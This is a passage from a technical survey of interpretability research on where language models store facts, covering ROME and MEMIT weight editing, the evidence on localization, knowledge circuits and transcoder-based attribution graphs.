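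The most serious doubt is whether models use the alternative paths at all. Hochman and colleagues say that the deeper layers may not enrich the subject in a normal run, and that the paths could be remnants of training. In such a run, layer 8 never receives the output of layer 4 directly.

A circuit that works by itself may still not serve as a backup when another circuit is removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits in GPT-2 for the task about John and Mary. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each circuit chose the correct name every time when everything else was set to zero. The paper concludes that such redundancy is part of normal operation. However, removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46 percent, even though more than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained. The 96 shared connections may have been essential,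 or the rest of the model may have interfered with the remaining circuit.

### Consequences for a one-layer claim

Hochman and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single layer turns "Angela Merkel" into everything the model needs, but they do not show that several layers each store part of the fact. One layer might combine "Angela" with "Merkel", a second might look up her language, and a third might convert the result into a form that attention can use. The model would need all three layers, but only the second would store the fact.

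A layer can also be necessary because it corrects the one before it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. Skipping such a layer would leave in place output from the previous layer that the model normally removes.

Searching for alternative paths tests a storage claim more directly. Suppose the claim is that MLPs in layers 13 to 22 of GPT-2 XL store Merkel's mother tongue. An experimenter could put Gates's vectors into those layers at the name's position and search for a path through the remaining layers, recording the margin as well as the top answer. If the model still answers "German", but not for an invented German name, layers 13 to 22 cannot be the only place that supplies the fact. If every path fails,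 those layers may be necessary for a step other than storage. An edit might then work by changing that step, which is how Hochman and colleagues explain successful edits in layers that do not seem to hold the fact.

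## Editing weights as a test of where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to the middle-layer MLPs of GPT-2 XL, then tested whether they could replace a single fact by changing the weights of one such MLP. They called the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Suppose an edit to one matrix swaps "German" for "French" as a person's language, and the model then gives the new answer however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other people. Meng and colleagues reasoned that anyone who can make such an edit must understand well how the matrix stores the fact. The edit works well, but it is much less clear that its success reveals where the original fact was stored.

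### Deriving the rank-one edit

ROME changes the second of the MLP's two matrices, $W$, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory linking patterns of neuron activity (the keys) to outputs (the values). Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the old values as the columns of $V$. They assume that training found the $W$ with the smallest total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Such a matrix satisfies

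$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

The edit has to give Merkel's key, $k_*$, a new value $v_*$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ therefore minimizes the same error under the condition that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Solving this with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, gives

$$\hat{W} K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, the solution is

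$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

Substituting the new matrix into the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives the formula for $\Lambda$. Its numerator is the difference between the value the experimenter wants and the one the layer currently produces. In GPT-2 XL, the added term is "rank one", meaning that it is a column of 1,600 numbers multiplied by a row of 6,400, so 8,000 numbers determine the change to about 10 million weights.

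Nobody has a list of the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the neurons' activity on a sample of Wikipedia text. Its purpose becomes clearer if we work out what the edit does to some other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is the share of Merkel's change that another subject receives. Suppose the layer has only two neurons and Merkel's key is $(1, 1)$. The first neuron is typically twice as active as the second in ordinary text, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. A subject with key $(1, 0)$ receives 20 percent of the change, and one with key $(0, 1)$ receives 80 percent. If $C$ were the identity matrix, both would receive 50 percent. The edit therefore works mostly through neurons that are rarely active, which limits the damage to other subjects.

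To find $k_*$, the experimenter runs the model on the name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activity at the last subject token. To find $v_*$, the experimenter uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output at "Merkel" that makes the model predict "French" at the end of the prompt. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Angela Merkel is a", so that it still classifies her as the same kind of thing.

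The edit does not require $W$ to contain the original fact. The algebra works for any matrix of the right shape, and the search for $v_*$ accounts for how the later layers will process the new vector, so any evidence about storage has to come from how the edited model behaves.

### Success, paraphrase and specificity

Meng and colleagues scored the edits on CounterFact. The success score is the share of edits that make the new, false object more probable than the true one in the original wording. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the dataset's paraphrases. The specificity score uses its neighborhood prompts about other subjects, and counts how often the true object is still the more probable of the two. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

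| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed many neighboring facts, while the limited version often worked only for the original wording. ROME avoided both problems. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

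The scores are lenient because they only require the new object to be more probable than the old one. After ROME's edits, the new object's probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording but 62.7 points in the paraphrases. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

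To connect the edits to a location, Meng and colleagues repeated them at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 17. This was also the layer where the MLPs had the largest effect in causal tracing. But both peaks come from averages over many facts. They could coincide because the middle layers are generally a good place to intervene, even if individual facts are stored elsewhere.

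### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced a version called MEMIT that inserts thousands of facts together. With so many new pairs, MEMIT does not force the matrix to reproduce each one exactly. It minimizes the squared error over the old and new pairs together, which gives the change

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

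Here the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the target values and the current outputs. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the method protects existing facts. For a single new fact, the formula reduces to a scaled-down ROME edit, because MEMIT balances storing the new fact against preserving existing ones.

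MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, the researchers chose layers 3 to 8 using causal tracing. For each fact, they first found the vector they wanted at the last subject token after layer 8, then edited the MLPs in order from layer 3 up. The edit to layer 3 closed a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the edit to layer 4 closed a fifth of what remained, and so on until layer 8 closed the rest. They recalculated the activations after each step because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

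After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 percent for success, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for specificity (the unedited model's specificity was 83.5). With only a few edits, ROME's changes carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's. But ROME's performance began to decline at 32 edits, and after 10,000 consecutive edits all its scores were around 50 percent.

MEMIT is still a standard method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate a fact and then edit it. But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that with both ROME and MEMIT, specificity keeps falling as edits accumulate, and later edits erase earlier ones. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did. Researchers who use edits to test where a fact is stored should therefore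 restore the original weights before each new edit.

MEMIT divides each new fact about equally among six layers, while ROME puts it in one, and the model recalls the fact in both cases. Since the experimenter can decide how to distribute the new fact, a successful edit is weak evidence of how training distributed the old one.

### Edit success and causal tracing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether individual facts are easier to edit at layers where they have a strong causal tracing effect. This should hold if causal tracing shows where a fact is stored and editing works best there.

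They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of restoring five neighboring MLP layers, taking the strongest effect at any token. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, which they number from 1. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside the layers that MEMIT edits. They measured success with a rewrite score, the increase in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

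$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises "Sweden" from 2 to 51 percent as the location of a Spanish university would score 0.5.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6 percent, and both together 94.8 percent. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers made almost no difference.

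The 94.7 percent probably reflects little more than the contrast between layer 28, the last layer, and the others, because the average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every other layer tested. An edit made for the subject's position can hardly succeed in layer 28, because no later attention can carry the result to the final token. At the other layers, nearly every edit succeeded, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. Paraphrase scores are a fairer test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of their variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3 percent.

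Hase and colleagues also tried other editing tasks, in case replacing a fact was the wrong comparison. One variant erased the true answer, another strengthened it, and a third replaced it with whatever the model had answered when noise hid the subject. In a fourth, Fact Forcing, the experimenter adds noise to the subject's name and then edits the weights so that the model gives the true answer anyway. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the variant closest to causal tracing because it has the same input and goal.

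| Task | Editing method | Variance explained by layer | By tracing effect | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the fact | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Erase the fact | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen the fact | ROME | 88.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% |
| Fact Forcing | ROME | 42.2% | 0.4% | 42.5% |
| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning one layer | 69.7% | 10.4% | 72.4% |
| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

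Tracing results were related to editing success only under Fact Forcing, and clearly so only with fine-tuning. Even there, tracing explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variance than the layer alone. The result for erasing facts is perhaps the most surprising, since erasing a fact would seem to require knowing where it is stored.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where representations carry information about a fact, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the model's answer. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit in one layer can override what the model has accumulated in others. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which implies that it matters where information enters.

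The success rate of the edits makes it harder to argue that they targeted the right layers and causal tracing picked the wrong ones, even though tracing does not measure storage directly. If one edit changes the answer at layer 5 and a separate edit changes it at layer 25, then either both layers store the fact or an edit can succeed where the fact is not stored.

### How an edit can work without a stored fact

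*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains how the second possibility could arise. Patching a single direction could change "Paris" to "Rome" where replacing the whole MLP activation could not, because the MLP has more neurons than output dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so at least 4,800 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output, but activity in those dimensions can still differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

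Take an MLP with two neurons whose output is just the activity of the second. The Eiffel Tower prompt produces activity $(0, 0)$ and the Colosseum prompt $(2, 0)$. Both give an output of 0, so this MLP contributes nothing to telling the two apart. Suppose, however, that later layers would respond to an output of 1 by predicting "Rome". The experimenter now patches along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, replacing the Eiffel Tower's component in that direction with the Colosseum's:

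| Activity | Vector | MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Colosseum | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, patched along the diagonal | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Eiffel Tower, whole vector replaced | (2, 0) | 0 |

The patch turns a difference that normally has no effect on the model's answer into activity in the second neuron, which is otherwise inactive on both prompts. The answer changes only because the patch has created a pathway that the model does not normally use.

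A rank-one edit can do the same thing permanently. It adds $ab^{\top}$ to the matrix $W$, which contributes $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the output for any neuron activity $x$. The edit only needs $b \cdot x$ to be large for the subject and $a$ to push later layers toward the new answer. Neither vector has to match anything the layer did before. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the researchers closely reproduced ROME edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the part of each direction that $W$ ignores, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. In another task, they found a direction that changed the model's behavior even after they had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which cannot store what the model learned.

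They regard such edits as legitimate, since an edit is supposed to change the model and can do so by creating a new pathway. But an edit's success doesn't show that the layer already stored the fact. They compared the interventions mainly by rewrite score, so their experiments do not show that every ROME edit with good paraphrase and specificity scores works by creating a new pathway.

If this explanation is right, edits should work in almost any MLP that comes after the model has recognized the subject and before attention has finished reading from the subject's position. This fits the results of Hase and colleagues, whose edits succeeded across a broad range of layers but failed at the last one.

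### Edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem when they studied truthfulness, rather than the recall of single facts, in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had trained a small classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each selected head.

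Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads did much better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). But the difference might have come from the quality of the edits rather than the importance of the heads. The vectors came from the same activations as the classifiers, so a head on which the classifier did badly would also get a poor vector.

To remove this problem, they trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. Training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones on TruthfulQA questions, and only the chosen heads could contribute to the change. They then scored the model's own answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The edit at the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, so this result is not good evidence that the selected heads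 control truthfulness.

Editing sixteen heads might give the edit too much freedom, so the researchers also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads matched full fine-tuning, though the classifiers had not done well on any of the five. The selected heads kept a small advantage only when the model had to rank fixed answers instead of writing its own.

These numbers do not carry over to facts, because a general tendency such as truthfulness may be easier to change from many places than a single fact such as Merkel's mother tongue. In Alpaca-7B, the success of weak edits appeared to depend on their location, but the success of strong edits did not. With enough optimization, an edit can succeed at almost any location connected to the output, whatever that location originally did. This problem also applies to ROME, because it optimizes its edits too.

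### Spillover to other facts about the subject

If an edit replaced only one stored fact about Merkel, the model's answers about her birthplace and profession should stay the same. The usual specificity score does not test this, because it is based on the same question about other people. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added prompts about other facts involving the edited subject. They counted how often the model still assigned a higher probability to its original answer than to the inserted object. An unedited model scores 100 percent by construction.

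ROME scored 41.1 percent on GPT-2 XL, 48.5 on GPT-J and 53.6 on Llama 2 7B. So in GPT-2 XL, the inserted object ranked above the original answer on nearly 59 percent of questions unrelated to the edit. In one example, an edit changed the model's output for the footballer Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. When asked which club he plays for, the model then output "Shanghai Shenhua" instead of "FC Barcelona".

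The spillover occurs because ROME's key represents only the name, so the edit takes effect whenever the model processes "Messi", whatever the question. The new value therefore has to work for every question, and the later layers have to determine when "Chinese" is relevant. The penalty on "Lionel Messi is a" evidently does not prevent the spillover.

Liu and colleagues proposed editing a later MLP at the last token of the relation instead, where the model has seen both the name and the question. In GPT-2 XL they used layer 36 and added a constraint to protect other subjects:

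| Test on GPT-2 XL | ROME | Edit at the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrases | 96.4% | 71.5% |
| Same relation, other subjects | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Same subject, other relations | 41.1% | 78.5% |

Without the extra constraint, the score for other subjects fell to 35.1 percent. Neither site is better on every test, and the errors mostly reflect the information available to the MLP at each position. At the subject, it detects Messi but not the question, while at the relation it detects the question but distinguishes Messi less reliably from other players.

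The first row of the table also gives reason for caution about claims of where a fact is stored. Two edits, made at different tokens and in layers far apart, both succeeded every time with the original wording. An experimenter who had tried only one of them might have concluded that the fact was stored at that location.

### Edits that use the lookup stage

The choice of layer may still matter. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by changing any step the model needs, whether or not that step contains the fact. For instance, editing a layer that combines "Angela" with "Merkel" could make it produce a vector that later layers associate with French.

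This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not edit any weights. It also seems too narrow to cover all the results. On average, the name needed no further processing after layer 5 in one of their models and layer 8 in the other, but ROME edits to GPT-J succeeded as late as layer 25 of 28. GPT-J may finish processing names in later layers than their models do, but an edit that adds a new pathway would work in those late layers even if the model needed nothing from them.

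The best evidence that knowing a fact's location can help with editing it comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods measure only effects on the final answer, and so tend to select the components that extract a fact and write it out. Editing those components may leave the fact in the model, where it can still be retrieved with a different question. They looked instead for the MLPs that add the fact to the subject's vector, a stage they call fact lookup.

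They located this stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at every layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then looked for the MLPs whose effect passed through those components.

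Next, they fine-tuned only the chosen components to replace the facts. They compared editing the lookup MLPs with editing components chosen by causal tracing, random components, random MLPs, all the MLPs and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters, so the size of the edit could not explain the difference in their results.

Edits to the lookup MLPs were more robust. When Guo and colleagues tested the facts with multiple-choice questions, the models were less likely to give the old answers. When they retrained the models on half the original facts, the other half returned more slowly or not at all. Classifiers also detected more signs of the new answer in the models' activations. By contrast, edits guided by methods that trace only the output often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with the results of Hase and colleagues.

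This is stronger evidence than an isolated successful edit, because editing the lookup MLPs worked better than editing random alternatives on tests that the training did not directly target. It supports a claim about a stage of recall more than a claim about a particular fact, because Guo and colleagues usually edited 16 or 64 facts at once and, for the athletes, used the same layers for all of them. The lookup MLPs could be where those facts are stored, or they could be the last place where a change affects every later use of them.

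### Running the same edit everywhere

A useful editing test has to compare the claimed location with others. To test the claim that layers 13 to 22 of GPT-2 XL store Merkel's mother tongue, an experimenter would make the same edit, from "German" to "French", separately in each of the 48 layers. Every layer should get the same number of optimization steps and the same limit on the size of the weight change. Otherwise, a layer that needs a large change could look as good as one that needs a small one.

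Testing the edit on the original wording is nearly useless for this comparison, since edits succeed at almost every layer. The experimenter should instead record whether the answer changes in wordings not used to make the edit and in a multiple-choice question, whether the model still gives the correct language for other German speakers, and whether it still gives Merkel's correct birthplace and profession. The experimenter can then compare the average result for layers 13 to 22 with the average for each of the other runs of ten consecutive layers.

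As a further check, the experimenter could draw, say, 50 random sets of MLP neurons or attention heads from the whole model, each with as many editable parameters as one of the ROME edits, and train the best edit for each. ROME's formula does not apply to attention heads, so the experimenter would need to edit both the random sets and the claimed layers with a method that works on all of them, such as fine-tuning. If ten of the 50 random sets do as well as the claimed layers, the edit gives little reason to think those layers are special.

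Edits to the claimed layers could still work best because those layers are convenient for editing *any* fact. The experimenter can test this by running the same comparison on facts that causal tracing or another method assigns to different layers. If the best layer for editing stays the same when the supposed location changes, the advantage of that layer is probably a property of the model and not of the fact. An invented person is an even simpler control, because the model has no stored mother tongue for them. If teaching it one also works best in layers 13 to 22, the advantage of those layers in Merkel's case is not evidence that they store her mother tongue.

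## Tracing circuits with attribution graphs

Patching and editing can show that a component affects the answer, but not what it passes on to the next component. Circuit tracing is meant to map those connections in a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. Most nodes in the graph have a layer and a token position.

### Pruning connections between heads and MLPs

The older way to find a circuit treats each attention head and each MLP as a node. Every component reads the sum of what earlier components wrote, so an experimenter can subtract one component's contribution from the input of one other component and leave the other connections alone. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, did this for facts, mainly in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They scored each connection $e$ by how much the log probability of the correct object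 $o$ fell without it:

$$S(e) = \log p(o) - \log p_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

If the score was below a threshold, they removed the connection for good and went on to the next. Whatever survived was the circuit.

They built one circuit per relation, using facts whose object the model already ranked in its top ten, and then tested the circuit with everything else removed. With less than 10 percent of the model's connections, the circuits kept the correct object in the top ten for 73 percent of these facts on average. On facts held back from the search, the average was 47 percent, compared with 44 percent for the full model and zero for random circuits of the same size. Results varied widely between relations:

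| Relation | Connections kept | Circuit, facts used in the search | Full model, held-back facts | Circuit, held-back facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's native language | 92 | 76% | 50% | 76% |
| Country's language | 329 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Capital city | 451 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Color inside a fruit | 433 | 20% | 93% | 13% |

The native-language circuit, which covers the relation in the Merkel prompt, scored higher on new people than the whole model did. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components had lowered the model's score. But a high top-ten score is easy to get when a relation has few possible answers. A circuit that promoted German, French, English and seven other languages for everyone would also score well, without holding any information about Merkel.

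Yao and colleagues also followed one fact, "The official language of France is French", through its circuit. One head in layer 14 attends to the relation and writes tokens such as "language". Another head in the same layer reads from "France", and its decoded output already includes "French". After the MLP in layer 17, "French" is the top token at the end of the prompt. This resembles the three-stage account, except that the rank of "French" improved gradually through the early and middle layers. Because they decoded the components with the unembedding, their interpretation of the circuit has the same weaknesses as the logit lens.

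The nodes in such a circuit are also coarse. An MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons and takes part in many unrelated computations, so knowing that the layer 17 MLP matters for France does not explain what it does there.

### From transcoder to attribution graph

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to break MLPs into smaller parts. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers call the units features, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of Texas.

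Ameisen and colleagues based their method on a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let $r^{\ell}$ be the vector that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads. The activities of the features, $z^{\ell}$, and the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output, $\hat{m}^{\ell}$, are

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, r^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

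JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{m}^{\ell}$ and the real output, plus a penalty for active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7 percent.

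The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the MLP and transcoder outputs at each layer and token, and add these differences back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from that run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the constants would correct the errors of even a useless one.

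After these changes, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error constants and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activity multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight adds up every direct route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, including routes through attention heads to later tokens. Here is a graph with three nodes and invented numbers:

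| Edge | Activity of the source | Weight | Edge strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature to "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Texas" feature to "Austin" output | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "Dallas" feature to "Austin" output | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The "Texas" feature has no other input, so its activity is 2. The two edges into "Austin" add 4 to its logit. The direct edge from "Dallas" adds only 1 of this, but removing "Dallas" would lower the logit by all 4, because "Texas" would become inactive too.

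The edges may give wrong predictions for large changes. Suppose the "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1.5. Halving the activity of "Dallas" would lower the input to "Texas" from 2 to 1 and switch it off, so the contribution to "Austin" would fall to 0.5 instead of 2.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering its target. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

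$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, "Texas" supplies 75 percent of the input to "Austin" and "Dallas" supplies the other 25 percent. "Dallas" also supplies all the input to "Texas". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is therefore $0.25 + 0.75 \times 1 = 1$, and the influence of "Texas" is 0.75. The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as highly as one that promotes it.

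They then look at texts that activate each remaining feature and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". They do this by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked in every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a way to automate this grouping.

The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Researchers change the activity of a group of features, calculate how this would alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold the outputs at those values, and let the later layers run normally. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, changing A will almost always change B within the held range, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so this result does little to test the graph. A better test is whether the change in B then affects a third feature and the model's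 answer as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. A correct answer doesn't show which it did. Yao and colleagues noticed this problem in GPT-2, which still gave the two-step answer after they deleted the words for the first step from a two-step question.

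The graph for Haiku contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. These two groups together activated features that promote "Austin" and also raised its score directly. The shortcut was an edge from "Dallas" directly to the features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital mostly unaffected, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something other than a capital. (To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which is a stronger change than removing it.)

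The most direct test in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas identified the model's "California" features. Suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" features on the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". The paper reports similar swaps with other places, and some swaps to places that are not US states needed stronger activation.

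The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use the state to find the capital. If the direct association were the only route, replacing Texas with California should not produce Sacramento. But the swap does not measure how much each route contributes in a normal run. Nanda's concern about swaps made with the Jacobian lens also applies here, because the "California" features may already carry part of "Sacramento". Like those swaps, this one does not identify the weights that store either fact.

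The Dallas prompt was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What a layer number means in these graphs

The layer identified by causal tracing is the one where the experimenter restored a vector, whereas a feature's layer in a cross-layer transcoder graph is the one where the feature reads its input. The feature can also write to every later layer, so a "Texas" feature at layer 3 may represent computation that the model's own MLPs do in layers 3 to 12.

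Ameisen and colleagues show the difference with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". They made one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with per-layer transcoders, which imitate each MLP separately. The per-layer graph had a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with features at layer 1. Such chains may exist because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information that newer output would otherwise obscure.

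If a chain only repeats the same information, combining its steps makes the graph easier to read and loses little. But the per-layer graph also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this, so a researcher who relied on it could place the recall of Denmark too early.

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip a step that the original network performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network whose algorithm is known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs. Its first layer checks whether the first two differ and whether the last two differ, and its second layer checks whether both results are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only features in the first.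 These features detected whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final result directly into the second layer, so the transcoder placed the last step a layer too early and bypassed the intermediate results. The per-layer transcoders kept both steps.

The training penalty favors this kind of shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has only $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times the combined length of a feature that writes to one. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would incur roughly four times the penalty of a single one, so the penalty encourages reusing early features.

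Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the measured contribution to the answer came from layers 0 and 1 with a cross-layer transcoder, but was spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the difference does not prove that the per-layer graphs are right.

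Per-layer transcoders are better suited to claims about which layer holds a fact, since each feature writes only to the layer where it reads, but they usually explain less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. A researcher tracing a fact backward through a graph has to stop at an error node, because nothing leads into it.

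When using a cross-layer transcoder, it is sensible to report both where a feature reads and where it writes. Suppose a "German" feature reads from "Merkel" at layer 2 but writes most strongly to layers 6 to 9. The transcoder was trained to reproduce the MLP outputs at those later layers, so they are better candidates for the lookup than layer 2. A researcher could test them by patching.

### How closely the graphs match the model

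The hardest check runs the replacement model without error constants or frozen values. In this test, the replacement's top token matched the original 18-layer model's in 50 percent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by choosing tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7 percent match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the study's own tasks. Because the match rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts, anyone tracing facts should measure it on factual prompts.

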